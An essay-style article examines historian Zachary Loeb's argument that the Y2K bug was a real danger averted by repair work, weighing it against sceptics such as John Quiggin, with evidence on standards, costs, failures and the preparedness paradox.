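# Zachary Loeb on the Year 2000 computer problem and predictions of technological disaster

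## Loeb's research and the origin of the two-digit year

The Year 2000 problem (Y2K, or the millennium bug) was the risk that computers storing years as two digits would miscalculate or fail on dates from 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent much of the late 1990s finding and repairing the flaw. Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology and disasters at Purdue University in Indiana, argues that Y2K was a real danger and that this work averted it. The date passed without a catastrophe, and many people concluded that there had never been much to worry about. In Loeb's view, people briefly understood in the 1990s how much of ordinary life depended on computers, most of them out of sight, and those who now remember Y2K as a hoax have forgotten this.

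### Loeb's writing on Y2K

As a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, Loeb told Omnia, a magazine at the university, "I study the end of the world." In the same profile he said that COVID-19 was not going to be "an extinction-level event", and that in any crisis people face the end of the world "as they know it". The subtitle of his dissertation, "Y2K and the World As We Have Come to Know It", uses almost the same words.

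In that dissertation, *Approaching Midnight* (2023), Loeb asks how different groups of Americans made sense of Y2K and prepared for what it might bring. He follows four groups: the information technology professionals who did the remediation (finding, repairing or replacing, and testing systems that could mishandle dates after 1999); the congressional committees that assessed the risk; the mass media that reported it; and the community groups that organised locally in case services failed. He did part of the research at the Charles Babbage Institute, an archive for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, which has two major Y2K collections and made him its Tomash Fellow for 2021–22. Yost's *Zachary Loeb Named New Tomash Fellow* quotes his thesis at the time, that "far from being a hoax or joke", Y2K was a serious threat that "legions of individuals" worked to reduce.

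In his dissertation, Loeb uses the phrase "the condescension of hindsight" to criticize people who treat the earlier worry as little more than a "techno-panic" because they know how 1 January 2000 turned out. The criticism is fair because nobody in 1998 knew the outcome, and it would be fair even if the danger had been much smaller than people feared. But this also means that a history of how people perceived the risk cannot settle how large the risk was. That requires a different kind of evidence, about what would have happened without the repairs.

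His chapter *Waiting for Midnight* (2022), in the computing history collection *Abstractions and Embodiments*, is also about perception. In April 2022 he gave the Babbage Institute's Tomash lecture, "Counting Down to Zero Zero". Yost (2022) reports in *Loeb Delivers 2022 Tomash Fellow Lecture on Y2K History* that Loeb argued Y2K became a non-event because organisations around the world had put years of work and money into fixing the problem.

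Most readers will have met the argument in his shorter essays. The first ran in the Washington Post in 2019, for the twentieth anniversary. Made by History, a series in which historians write about current events, began at the Post and later moved to TIME. Bunk's *Zachary Loeb*, an index of his popular articles, lists two Made by History pieces from 2024. "Y2K Sent a Warning. The CrowdStrike Outage Shows We Failed to Heed It" came out on 24 July, days after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The other, on 18 December, accompanied the release of the comedy film *Y2K*. Outside that series he has published "Life's A Glitch" (Real Life, September 2022), "Apocalypse When" (Empty Set, December 2025) and *New Initials, Old Issues* (Social Science Research Council, May 2026), which turns to AI. He also advised CNN on its documentary series about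 Y2K and appeared in it.

In a radio interview from the end of 2024, KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), Loeb explained why people misremember Y2K. If you do what a crisis requires, he said, very often "people will then remember it as being a joke". This is usually called the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed.

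Loeb is writing a book, which Purdue University lists under the tentative title *Almost Midnight*. The Social Science Research Council describes him as "currently completing" it in the contributor profile *Zachary Loeb*, which was online in May 2026. Neither institution names a publisher or publication date. Until the book appears, his essays are the most accessible version of his argument.

### The arithmetic of the defect

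Loeb explains the fault by working out the age of someone born in 1950.

| Year of the calculation | With four digits | With two digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1999 − 1950 = 49 | 99 − 50 = 49 |
| 2000 | 2000 − 1950 = 50 | 00 − 50 = −50 |

Subtracting two-digit years gives the right answer when both years begin with 19, because the 19s cancel out. If the later year begins with 20 and the earlier one with 19, the answer is 100 too low.

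Loeb describes three ways a computer might then respond to −50. It might carry on as before, since many programs do nothing important with the date. It might treat the number as correct and pass it into its databases, corrupting the records. Or it might stop working.

The middle case is the worst because the error can go unnoticed. If a program stores ages in a field that has no room for a minus sign, then in 2000 it gives the age of someone born in 1950 as 50, which is correct by luck. It gives the age of someone born in 1939 as 39 instead of 61, and 39 is a plausible age. Software made similar errors well before 2000. In an oral history of Y2K from Columbia Engineering, Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte Consulting's international Y2K teams, recalled a case from the late 1980s. A British grocer (he thought it was Marks & Spencer) took delivery of tinned meat with a use-by date of 01/00. The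 warehouse software read this as January 1900 and rejected the tins as more than 80 years old. The shop reordered, and the same thing happened.

A TIME timeline of the problem includes an example of an outright shutdown. In 1993 staff at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, turned their clocks forward to 1 January 2000 and the missile alert system crashed. The one-line entry omits how serious the crash was and how long the repair took, so it is good evidence that a date could stop an important system, but not of much more.

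Loeb writes that it was "next to impossible to predict" which of the three outcomes a particular system would suffer. Every system did the same subtraction, but the code around it varied, and very often nobody knew that code any longer. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer who became the best-known campaigner on Y2K, told Columbia Engineering that a bank might well have more than 50,000 programs, and that the first difficulty was finding the dates in them. David Jeffries, a vice president of development at IBM, remembered asking whether his company still had the source code, or the engineer who wrote it. If one program began to send four-digit years, every program that received its output had to change too, including those belonging to outside suppliers. Some of the trouble was in the hardware. William Pinson, who ran an upgrade effort for an oil-industry supplier, found clock chips that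 counted years in two digits whatever the software did.

Around 1990, de Jager set his personal computer to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched it off, waited ten minutes and switched it on again. As he remembered it, the computer showed the year as 1984. Careful reasoning from the two-digit problem would have predicted 1900, so the only way to find out how a system would behave was to test it. An organisation with thousands of systems had to run thousands of tests.

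### Cards, memory and standards

Loeb attributes the two-digit year to the high price of computer memory in the 1960s. Storing a year as two digits took half the space of four, and the practice continued after memory prices fell.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, gives a slightly different account in the same oral history. He traces the habit to punch cards, which offices used for decades before they had computers. The most popular card, IBM's, had 80 columns, each holding about one character, so people routinely left out the century to save space. Storage was still costly when early computers arrived, but Bellovin says that lengthening a record from 80 characters to 82 "was certainly doable". People kept to 80 because they were not planning that far ahead and because many early databases simply copied the cards. The two accounts are compatible but emphasize different causes.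 Scarce space explains how the habit began, but copying seems to me a better explanation than the price of memory for why it lasted into the 1970s and beyond.

The two-digit year then gained official backing. In the late 1960s the United States government wanted a technical standard for dates, a published rule that many organisations would follow so that their systems could exchange data. According to the TIME timeline, the White House ordered the National Bureau of Standards to settle the question in 1967, and the bureau kept the two-digit year under pressure from the Pentagon. The resulting standard, Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 4 (FIPS PUB 4), is dated 1 November 1968. According to EverySpec's catalogue entry, *FIPS PUB 4, Calendar Date*, it covered data passing between federal agencies, while agencies could choose whether to adopt it internally. Loeb quotes its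 description of a date as "a numeric code of six consecutive positions", which leaves two for the year. Agencies could extend the year to four digits when their information covered more than one century.

The other standard Loeb discusses, ANSI X3.30-1971, came from the private body that sets American industrial standards. The draft that American National Standards Committee X3 put out for comment in January 1970 made two-digit years the rule, so that 1 July 1967 became 670701, and allowed four digits "in certain applications". The final version reversed this. A 1971 summary describes a four-digit year that users "may" shorten to two digits, or even to one. The revised text of 1985, which the government adopted in the National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988), also uses four digits and allows users to omit the first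 two where the century is implied.

Loeb writes that both standards specified a six-digit date and mentioned the longer year only as a qualification. That is right for FIPS PUB 4, but the American standard of 1971 appears to have specified the longer year and made the shorter one the qualification. Both standards also put the year first, unlike his example of the format, MM/DD/YY. The first error matters a little for his argument, because programmers who followed the 1971 standard could have used a four-digit year but chose the short one. The standard therefore allowed the problem but did not impose it. It also applied only to the exchange of data, and the two-digit year was already a habit by 1964, when IBM kept it in its hugely successful System/360 computers.

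Still, allowing shortened years can do a lot of harm if nobody withdraws the permission. The 1988 federal standard took effect less than twelve years before 2000 and still allowed two digits. An international standard, ISO (1973), offered the same choice and also allowed a single digit. De Jager recalled an IBM office system that stored years as a single digit and went "haywire" on 1 January 1990, when its year went from 9 back to 0. The bureau's successor, NIST, did not issue a further revision, *Representation of Calendar Date for Information Interchange*, until November 1998. It was meant to clear up confusion over date formats and support the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion.

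### Bemer's warnings

Historians usually credit Robert Bemer (1920–2004) with seeing the problem first. Bemer was an American programmer who helped develop the business language COBOL and the character code ASCII. The Independent's obituary described him as a computer pundit who had understood the danger of two-digit years "probably before anyone else". According to the TIME timeline, he and 47 other computer scientists were lobbying for four-digit years as early as 1960. Loeb and the Computer History Museum both date the first published warning to a 1971 article.

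*What's the Date?* (Bemer, 1971) fills four pages of the Honeywell Computer Journal, a company publication, and two of those pages are calendars. Bemer discusses the merit of writing dates in the order year, month, day. His warning is a single sentence in a note near the end, after he explains that the new American standard lets users shorten the year to two digits or one: "extreme caution should be exercised in using these options for mechanical processing". He does not say what might go wrong or mention the year 2000. Loeb remarks that "extreme" is the only word in the warning that anyone could accuse of hyperbole. Arguably, a reader who did not already know about the problem would not have learned of it from this article.

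Bemer's own papers complicate the story further. In July 1970, while working for General Electric, he drafted a directive on how the company's machines should represent dates. He specified YYMMDD as the internal form, with a two-digit year, and cited four existing or forthcoming standards in support, including a 1966 Defense Department memorandum. He passed over the fact that one of the four, the international draft, called for a four-digit year unless omitting the century could cause no possible confusion. In his covering note, he wrote that "the outside world" wanted a change and that the company should get in step, so he may have been following rules he could not alter. But he also proposed surveying every date field in the division's files and then converting them gradually, which would have been a convenient time to put the century back.

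Bemer gave the warning plainly in February 1979, in an article called "Time and the Computer" for the magazine Interface Age. If programmers dropped the first two digits of the year, he wrote, "the program may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". According to the Computer History Museum's guide to his papers, the magazine had a much wider circulation than the Honeywell journal. TIME describes the reaction as "underwhelming".

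Recollections in the Columbia oral history suggest that people who noticed the two-digit year did not feel that it was theirs to deal with. Bellovin saw in the late 1960s that a programming language he was learning had no digits for the century, and "thought nothing of it". Capers Jones, a software researcher at IBM, said the company knew "pretty early", but he paid little attention until the 1990s because software had other date problems too. De Jager raised the matter in 1978, when he was a computer operator for IBM. His boss told him that it was 22 years away and said, "Relax, somebody will fix it by then." This was a reasonable answer for the boss, who would have had to pay for the repair out of his own budget, while the benefit would have gone to whoever held his job in 2000. Enough managers reasoned the same way that IBM, by TIME's account, did not publicly acknowledge the problem until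 1995.

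## Did repair work avert a disaster?

People who say Y2K was real may mean that the defect existed, that it would have caused serious disruption if nobody had fixed it, or that the repairs were worth their cost. A critic can agree that the defect existed but doubt that it would have caused serious disruption, or accept both claims and still think governments and companies wasted most of the money.

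Loeb argued his case most directly in his Washington Post essay of 30 December 2019, which also ran in Newsday (2019) and, slightly shortened, in the Star Tribune as *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* (2019). He states without qualification that the defect and the danger were real, and that there was no catastrophe because experts recognised the problem and people in power listened to them. He does not say which services would have failed, or for how long. He relies for the scale of the danger on John Koskinen, who ran the American government's Y2K effort and testified that everyone working on it believed they had avoided "a major risk of systemic failure".

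Loeb is more careful about the money, granting that it is "impossible to say that every cent was well spent". But in the same sentence, as printed, he writes that the $100 billion Americans spent "dwarfs the estimated cost of doing nothing", which would mean that they overpaid enormously. He must have meant the reverse. Both newspapers printed the same words, so the slip was probably in his own text. Even the corrected claim needs an estimate of what doing nothing would have cost, and he does not give one.

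### The campaign and its cost

Loeb dates serious attention in Washington to July 1996, when Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan warned President Clinton that programmers would have to check every line of computer code. In February 1998 Clinton created a council to coordinate the work and put Koskinen in charge. Two months later the Senate set up a committee, which held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters asking companies and agencies how ready they were. Abroad, the United Nations and the World Bank backed a small coordinating body, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which from February 1999 sent bulletins to officials in more than 170 countries. This activity shows that people in authority believed in the danger, though they could still have been wrong about its size.

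Loeb's cost figures of $100 billion for the United States and $8.5 billion for the federal government match those in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), which also cites a budget office figure of $8.34 billion for federal spending. According to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999), the $100 billion figure came from a Commerce Department study that covered 1995 to 2001, so part of it was a forecast. Other estimates were higher, such as the consultancy Gartner's $150 billion to $225 billion for American spending.

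The worldwide totals are much less certain. In an interview on 18 January 2000, published in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000), Koskinen said he had reached his own figure of $200 billion by assuming that the United States had spent about half of the world's total. He thought that estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion did "not correspond to reality". The Senate committee attributes the much-repeated $500 billion figure to a Newsweek journalist. A good deal of the spending also went on new computers that organisations would have bought within two or three years anyway.

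### What still broke

Loeb disputes the belief that "nothing happened" by pointing to hundreds of incidents after midnight. The official reports confirm his examples but make them sound less significant.

| Loeb's example | What American officials recorded in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Problems at more than a dozen nuclear plants | Minor glitches at seven American plants, none in safety systems |
| Delays to millions of dollars of Medicare payments | $50 million, one day late |
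| Cash machine trouble worldwide | Scattered faults, for example in China, Indonesia and Namibia |
| Problems with a satellite intelligence system | A failure in the ground station |

Loeb's "more than a dozen" may include foreign plants. In his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Thomas, the former head of Deloitte's Y2K teams, lists 15 reactor "shut-downs" in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. That word is wrong for the American reactors. Officials said in EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* (2000) that the glitches affected only support computers and that rebooting fixed most of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced in *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) that all 103 operating plants had made the transition safely.

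The satellite failure is a poor example for Loeb's purpose. Thomas writes that a botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and that it got only a little data from five satellites for several days afterwards. Repairs also filled the government pages of the Milwaukee telephone directory with errors. Repair work caused both problems, so they don't show what unrepaired systems would have done. The Senate committee warned that it had not verified each incident on its list or traced each one to Y2K.

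Most of the failures were trivial. Stuart Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, drew on a conference of Y2K managers held that January, which counted 80 per cent of the failures as insignificant, 16 per cent as brief interruptions to service and 4 per cent as significant.

The most harmful case Thomas describes began in January 2000, when a computer system used by nine British hospitals started miscalculating the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The software had worked perfectly for ten years and kept running, so no breakdown alerted anyone. Nobody caught the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

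### What the tests found

Failures after midnight came from systems that repairers had missed or mishandled. Tests before midnight are better evidence of what would have happened without repairs, because engineers could set an unrepaired system's clock forward and watch the result. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system locked everyone in or out and the time clocks stopped working. A Swedish utility tried it on a reactor's computers in 1998, and the reactor shut down. British engineers found that the Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired.

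Thomas picked striking cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults were. Surveys of whole organisations are more useful. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or roughly three machines, had a fault. Even these few could have disrupted production, because Kraft could not run a production line unmonitored and would have had to stop any process whose controller failed. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) gives a far higher rate for the Ministry of Defence, where 35 per cent of systems needed fixing and 18 per cent needed major work. It is unclear from the wording whether those are shares of its 30,000 vulnerable systems or of the 1,700 critical ones. Los Angeles County, according to Koskinen, estimated that about 60 per cent of its computer systems would have stopped, leaving it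 unable to pay its staff or its benefit claimants.

Fears about embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, proved largely unfounded. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999 the Senate committee was hearing a figure of 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower. Some of the alarm came from a loose use of the word "failure". British research in 1997 had found that about 5 per cent of embedded systems failed Y2K compliance tests, but the International Y2K Cooperation Center later explained that such a failure often meant wrong management information while the service itself continued. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which engineers tested for about a year before concluding that lifts had no problem.

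That leaves the software that handled money and records. Koskinen said that without the last two years of work the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, banks would have struggled to work out what they owed, and payrolls would have failed. He thought telecommunications and some power systems would have degraded more slowly. Koskinen was defending his own programme, and nobody can check the claim about the stock exchange. But financial and record-keeping software calculated with dates constantly, and what Los Angeles found is the sort of result we would expect if he was right.

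### The places that did little

The obvious objection to the claim that repairs averted a disaster is that many people did not make them and had little trouble. Donella Meadows (2000), an environmental scientist, wrote on 27 January 2000 that this self-congratulatory story "lost all credibility" as midnight passed in Asia and Russia, where the lights stayed on and the trains ran. In eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* (2005), Larry Seltzer asked why, if remediation had solved serious problems, none had appeared in poor countries that skipped it.

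John Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005) gives the fullest version of the sceptical argument. Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, had published his doubts in 1999, before the outcome was known. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and in November a British task force was telling travellers to avoid the country, but Italy had no serious trouble. Schools and small businesses that had ignored the problem reopened in January with few difficulties. Koskinen's council suggested that small firms had fixed their faults without reporting them. Quiggin replies that this amounts to saying that "fix on failure", the policy of repairing only the systems that break, had worked. The Senate committee's list gives him some support, since it reports malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of French small businesses, and France kept functioning.

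He also thinks that people could have predicted this. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting software met the new date early. Gartner expected 35 per cent of all failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin says that nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so Gartner's ratio implied that there would be none in 2000 either.

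This argument is weaker than it looks. If failures are independent, finding no critical failures over 35 per cent of the exposure is still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an average of as many as five or six over the rest (3 × 65/35 ≈ 5.6). It is even weaker evidence about failures that would all arrive on one night. Organisations had also repaired many of their systems by then. And some failures did occur in 1999. In late December thousands of British shops could not take cards, because terminals supplied by the bank HSBC looked four working days ahead and rejected the year 2000.

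### Loeb's replies, tested on Italy

Loeb answers the objection from abroad by arguing that other countries relied less on computers than Americans had assumed and benefited from fixes that Americans had already worked out.

The first reply is right about much of the world. Koskinen found that many developing countries ran their power and telephone systems on analogue equipment with gauges, which didn't use dates. In Russia and Ukraine, operators could run some power stations by hand. But Quiggin calls the reply "absurd" for Italy, where computers were widespread, and he is right. He adds that old software was supposed to be the main problem, so rich countries with ageing systems should have suffered most.

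Loeb's other reply is stronger. Umpleby writes that Italy appointed a coordinator in late 1998 but provided no office, staff or budget for months. When the coordinator eventually began checking with the key utilities, they said, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies that depended on Italian power and telephones had apparently been working with the utilities for some time, and nobody had told the government. American officials heard much the same from multinationals in the autumn of 1999, and decided as a result not to evacuate citizens from countries they had thought at risk. This makes it less likely that the account was just a convenient story Y2K managers told each other afterwards.

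The late starters also had far less to do. At first nobody knew which devices contained a date. Once early starters had published what they found, late starters could go straight to the vulnerable ones. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems in power, water and gas networks that worried people most. Software tools improved too, and the cost of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents. The Conversation adds that suppliers sent software patches around the world, which protected customers who had not prepared.

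Italy also did more than the objection supposes. Thomas reproduces estimates that it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line (a rough stand-in for the number of computers), compared with $195 in the United States. But Americans had already been spending for years, and their full $100 billion comes to about $580 per line, so Italy still got by on about a sixth as much per line. Unrepaired systems in Italy did show the defect. Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, the central court in Bari lost its 1999 data, and 20 small town governments reported problems.

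Italy's experience therefore supports Loeb's explanation of why the late starters escaped, but it also lets Quiggin ask the awkward question of why Australia did not copy others if doing so was so cheap. Some organisations had to make repairs before others could copy them, and a bank with millions of lines of its own code could not download a patch for it. Koskinen said that federal agencies which began in 1995 were still working as hard as they could in the middle of 1999. For organisations with simpler systems, waiting would probably have been the better policy.

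### Testing everything or fixing on failure

Fixing systems only after they fail works better or worse depending on how many break and whether they break at the same time. A hypothetical company has 1,000 systems, 50 of which are faulty, but it does not know which ones. Testing a system costs $10,000, so testing them all costs $10 million. Each faulty system costs the company $10,000 for every day it is down, and the repair team can fix one a day. Repairs cost the same before or after the date, so they do not affect the comparison.

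If the 50 systems fail on different days, each is down for one day and the total loss is $500,000. If they all fail on 1 January, they have to queue for repair. The first is down for one day, the second for two and the last for 50. That adds up to 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 days and a loss of $12.75 million.

| Faulty systems | Test everything | Fix on failure, different days | Fix on failure, all at once |
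|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10 million | $500,000 | $12.75 million |
| 5 | $10 million | $50,000 | $150,000 |

With 50 faults, testing everything is worthwhile only if the failures are simultaneous. With five faults, it is wasteful even then, which is why the sharp fall in the number of faults forecast for embedded chips mattered so much. Suppose another company publishes a list of the 100 systems that could have the fault, and testing only those costs $1 million. A company that starts late and has 50 faults can then avoid a $12.75 million loss for a tenth of the cost of testing everything. Its low spending would not be evidence that the danger was imaginary.

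Thomas thinks Y2K differed from ordinary software bugs because it could make many systems fail at once. Seltzer counters that redundancy makes modern systems robust, but a backup that runs the same program has the same fault. On the last day of 1996, a leap-year error shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran identical software and escaped only because its staff heard about the failure in time to override it. Umpleby reports that some power equipment failed on the night of the Y2K rollover, but demand was so low that other plants had enough spare capacity to cover for it.

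Quiggin expected failures to be spread over months, and for accounting software he was partly right. He also exempted from fix on failure "a few mission-critical systems" that must run continuously, such as aircraft navigation. That exception seems misplaced, because the strongest evidence of danger concerns payroll, benefits and banking, much of which ran in overnight batches and would fall outside his definition. A team cannot repair a million lines of undocumented code between one payday and the next. Loeb credits the programmers on watch that night for the quick repairs. They were fixing on failure, and they could keep up because earlier work had left few faults to fix.

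### Whether the money was well spent

The Senate committee judged the spending "necessary" on the evidence it had in 1998 and early 1999. That is a fair defence of the decision to start, but it does not show that organisations spent sensibly or should have kept spending at the same rate once the forecasts for chips had collapsed. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the market research firm IDC had concluded that hype wasted $70 billion worldwide, a little over a fifth of IDC's estimate of total spending. The chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC had based its comparison on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology.

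Koskinen cites the spending itself as evidence, telling Uenuma (2019) in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* that companies do not spend $100 billion on a problem they don't think is serious. Quiggin persuasively replies that a manager who overspent on Y2K ran almost no risk, while one who underspent and suffered a breakdown faced blame and, especially in English-speaking countries, lawsuits. Koskinen had conceded as much in 2000, remarking that after a major failure no executive could say, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

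Few estimates compare the cost of repair with the cost of failure. The British government estimated that a breakdown of its main tax systems could have cost up to ten times the £30 million spent on repairing them. That is a good return, but these systems were among the most important in the country, and repairing less important equipment, such as a photocopier, would have returned less. Quiggin complains that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and then published a 17-page report with no attempt to weigh costs against benefits.

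The defect was undoubtedly real, and Loeb is very probably right that leaving it unrepaired would have caused serious disruption, chiefly to banking, payrolls and government payments. The evidence that power and water systems would have collapsed is much weaker. No one has shown that the whole $100 billion was justified, and some of it almost certainly was not.

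## Expert warnings, predictions of doom and what was forgotten

Loeb thinks Y2K became a joke because people remember the wrong predictions. In *What to Know About the Real Y2K Problem Before You Watch Y2K*, Loeb (2024) distinguishes the computer professionals who warned of disaster to prevent it from the people who simply announced it was coming. He writes that trade publications used words like "doomsday" as "a call to action" and not "a premonition of defeat". Some programmers called the problem a dragon but said they could slay it with enough time and money.

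A warning in this sense is a conditional claim that something bad will happen if nobody acts. If people act and nothing happens, the claim was not false. A prophecy is a claim that the bad thing will happen whatever people do, so a quiet New Year refutes it. Programmers who gave warnings wanted people to repair their computers, while prophets could only tell people to get out of the way of the disaster.

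### What the specialists expected

According to Loeb, most people in the computer industry and government felt by 1998 that they had the problem under control. By the last months of 1999 they agreed that it would be "a bump in the road", with disruptions no worse than a winter storm's. The Senate's Y2K committee complained about "sensationalists" in its final report before January 1, 2000.

In 1998 it seems to have been too early for experts to be confident about the outcome. In *Y2K Sent A Warning*, Loeb (2024) quotes Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, who had surveyed ten of the largest energy utilities. Bennett told the committee's first hearing, in 1998, that he could not be optimistic and was "genuinely concerned about the prospects of power shortages". In MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* (1999), the columnist recalled telling American television viewers in November 1998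 to expect "a few pretty bad situations" but no catastrophes, and that "nobody knows".

Some specialists were much gloomier. Edward Yourdon, a well-known writer on software engineering, published *Time Bomb 2000* with Jennifer Yourdon. MIT Libraries' *Year 139* (2011) places the book in a line of failed end-of-the-world predictions going back to 1186. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, suggested that industry "gurus" expected the worst because clients call them in only when a project is in serious trouble, so after a few years they lose faith in everyone else's ability to finish one.

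The calm experts in Loeb's account are mostly people who did or supervised the repairs. They had the best information, but also reasons to sound calm. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a deep global recession at 70 per cent, and AVweb's *Why the Millennium Bug Won't Bite* expressed concern that such forecasts could frighten investors into causing one. De Jager told Columbia Engineering that no bank with an unrepaired fault would have told the newspapers, because its customers would have rushed to withdraw their money.

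The experts' private actions are better evidence of what they expected than their public reassurances. Thomas and de Jager both acted as if they expected nothing worse than a winter storm. Thomas was "pretty confident" by late 1999 because failures had not multiplied as the date approached, but he still stored dried food and filled his baths with water. De Jager spent New Year's Eve on a flight from Chicago to London.

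### What the public saw

TIME's cover for 18 January 1999 read "THE END OF THE WORLD!?!" above a picture of computers raining from the sky. Loeb complains that the article paid more attention to people preparing for the worst than to people fixing the problem. TIME was more measured in the subheading of *The History And The Hype*, which allowed that computer scientists "may disarm the Y2K bomb in time", but the cover was easier to remember.

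In November 1999 the American network NBC broadcast *Y2K: The Movie*, in which planes fell from the sky and nuclear plants melted down. Y2K experts told the trade paper Computerworld that the film "trivializes the whole problem". The plane crashes were particularly unlikely because, as a writer in The New York Review of Books explained, the chips in cars and aircraft usually count the hours a machine has been running and don't track the year.

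De Jager saw for himself how the press chose its stories. In mid-1999 the Toronto Star asked to photograph him with his survival supplies. When he replied that he had only the two weeks of food that any sensible Canadian keeps for blizzards, the paper lost interest.

The most certain predictions often came from people with no technical background. Christianity Today pointed out that none of the leading religious doomsayers was a programmer. Among them, Gary North had a doctorate in history, and Michael Hyatt was a publishing executive with a philosophy degree. A journalist who had once believed North quotes him in The American Prospect as saying, "Of course I want to see Y2K bring down the system". North is the clearest case for Loeb's distinction because he hoped for the disaster that programmers were working to prevent.

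Loeb adds that public interest intensified just as the experts were relaxing. The scholarly essay *'Party Over, Oops, Out of Time'* also says that popular fear grew in the last two or three years of the century, and finds it strongest in the United States. The Star Tribune cites a poll from about a year before the date, in which 59 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned, but one poll cannot show when fear peaked. Loeb's evidence for 1999 is a magazine cover, a film and an episode of *The Simpsons*, which show what editors and producers thought would sell. His claim about timing is plausible but not proved.

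### "Doomsday 2000"

The repair campaign began with talk of doom. Loeb told KSJD that computer professionals began to take Y2K seriously in 1993, largely because of de Jager's Computerworld article "Doomsday 2000". De Jager says the magazine chose the title, but his text was hardly milder. He compared the industry to a driver who can see that he is about to hit the car in front but cannot stop, and wrote, "What we have delivered is a catastrophe." One 1999 summary, in *The Y2K Computer Bug*, has him arguing that disaster "is inevitable", which is an understandable reading of the article.

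De Jager (1997) later put the condition first, beginning *You've got to be Kidding!* with "Unless they are fixed". He tells readers that thinking about the danger will make it less likely. He adds that they need not believe him, because they can enter 00 as a year in their own systems and see what happens. This fits Loeb's idea of a warning very well, because he told readers how to prove him wrong.

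De Jager still exaggerated when he wrote that all the world's computers would go "on strike", because many would have carried on as before. But he had a good reason for urgency. He imagined one person reading a company's 100 million lines of code at one line per second, eight hours a day, five days a week, which would take more than 13 years. He wanted companies to finish their repairs by the end of 1998 to leave a full year for testing, so managers had to start before the danger was certain.

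Rob England, who promoted Y2K work for a software vendor in Asia and the Pacific, told Columbia Engineering that organisations "needed panicking" because hardly any did much until the last couple of years before 2000. If he is right, frightening language helped get the work done, and Loeb cannot treat it only as a distraction.

Loeb's distinction resolves some of this tension. It separates what de Jager wanted from what North wanted, and it explains why a quiet New Year refuted North but not de Jager. It explains less about the effect of their words. Loeb defends the word "doomsday" by pointing to what the specialists meant, but a newspaper reader could not see that. A manager who read the word could order an audit, while someone with no programs to repair could only worry or buy tinned food. *Forget Your Computer*, an essay from May 1999, describes how prudent caution among computer experts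 could become alarming in the popular media because most people knew so little about the technology. Loeb says that people remember "the early hyperbolic warnings", and many of the early warnings came from specialists.

Timing gives him a better defence than motive does. Alarm was much more useful before organisations started work than afterwards, but there is little sign that it slowed the repairs even in 1999. Paul Ingevaldson, who ran technology for the global operations of the retailer Ace Hardware, recalled Y2K as one of the few projects that users did not constantly interrupt. The late predictions did more harm to the people who believed them than to the repairs. A critic in Evangelical Times' *Y2K* worried about Christians who had sold their homes and moved to the country.

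Loeb also points to local groups who prepared by planning to look after each other. They set up food banks and got to know their neighbours so they could check on them. Bob Stilger, who ran a community organisation in the American Northwest, worked with Washington State University on a television programme about this kind of preparation, which reached 300 communities. These groups gave people who could not repair a computer something sensible to do, and their preparations would also have helped in an actual winter storm.

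### When nothing happens

In the KSJD interview, the host asked Loeb whether society could handle a similar threat today. Loeb borrowed his answer from Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, who called himself a pessimist about probabilities and an optimist about possibilities. One difficulty Loeb raised was the preparedness paradox, in which preventing a disaster makes the warning look like a false alarm. Harrington's *No, Y2K Wasn't a World-Ending Disaster. It Also Wasn't a Silly Hoax* describes the same problem for experts, who look incompetent if they fail to prevent a disaster and seem to have caused a panic over nothing if they succeed.

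A small calculation shows why people could learn so little from the quiet New Year. Suppose someone initially thinks the danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 95 per cent with repairs and 5 per cent without them. If it is imaginary, there will be no disaster either way.

| | Chance of a quiet New Year if the danger is real | Chance if it is imaginary | Belief that it was real, after a quiet New Year |
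|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs made | 95% | 100% | 49% |
| No repairs | 5% | 100% | 5% |

If nothing happens after repairs, belief in the danger should fall only from 50 to 49 per cent (0.475/0.975). If nothing happens without repairs, it should fall to 5 per cent (0.025/0.525). Someone who hears only that nothing happened, and does not ask whether anyone made repairs, will treat the first case like the second.

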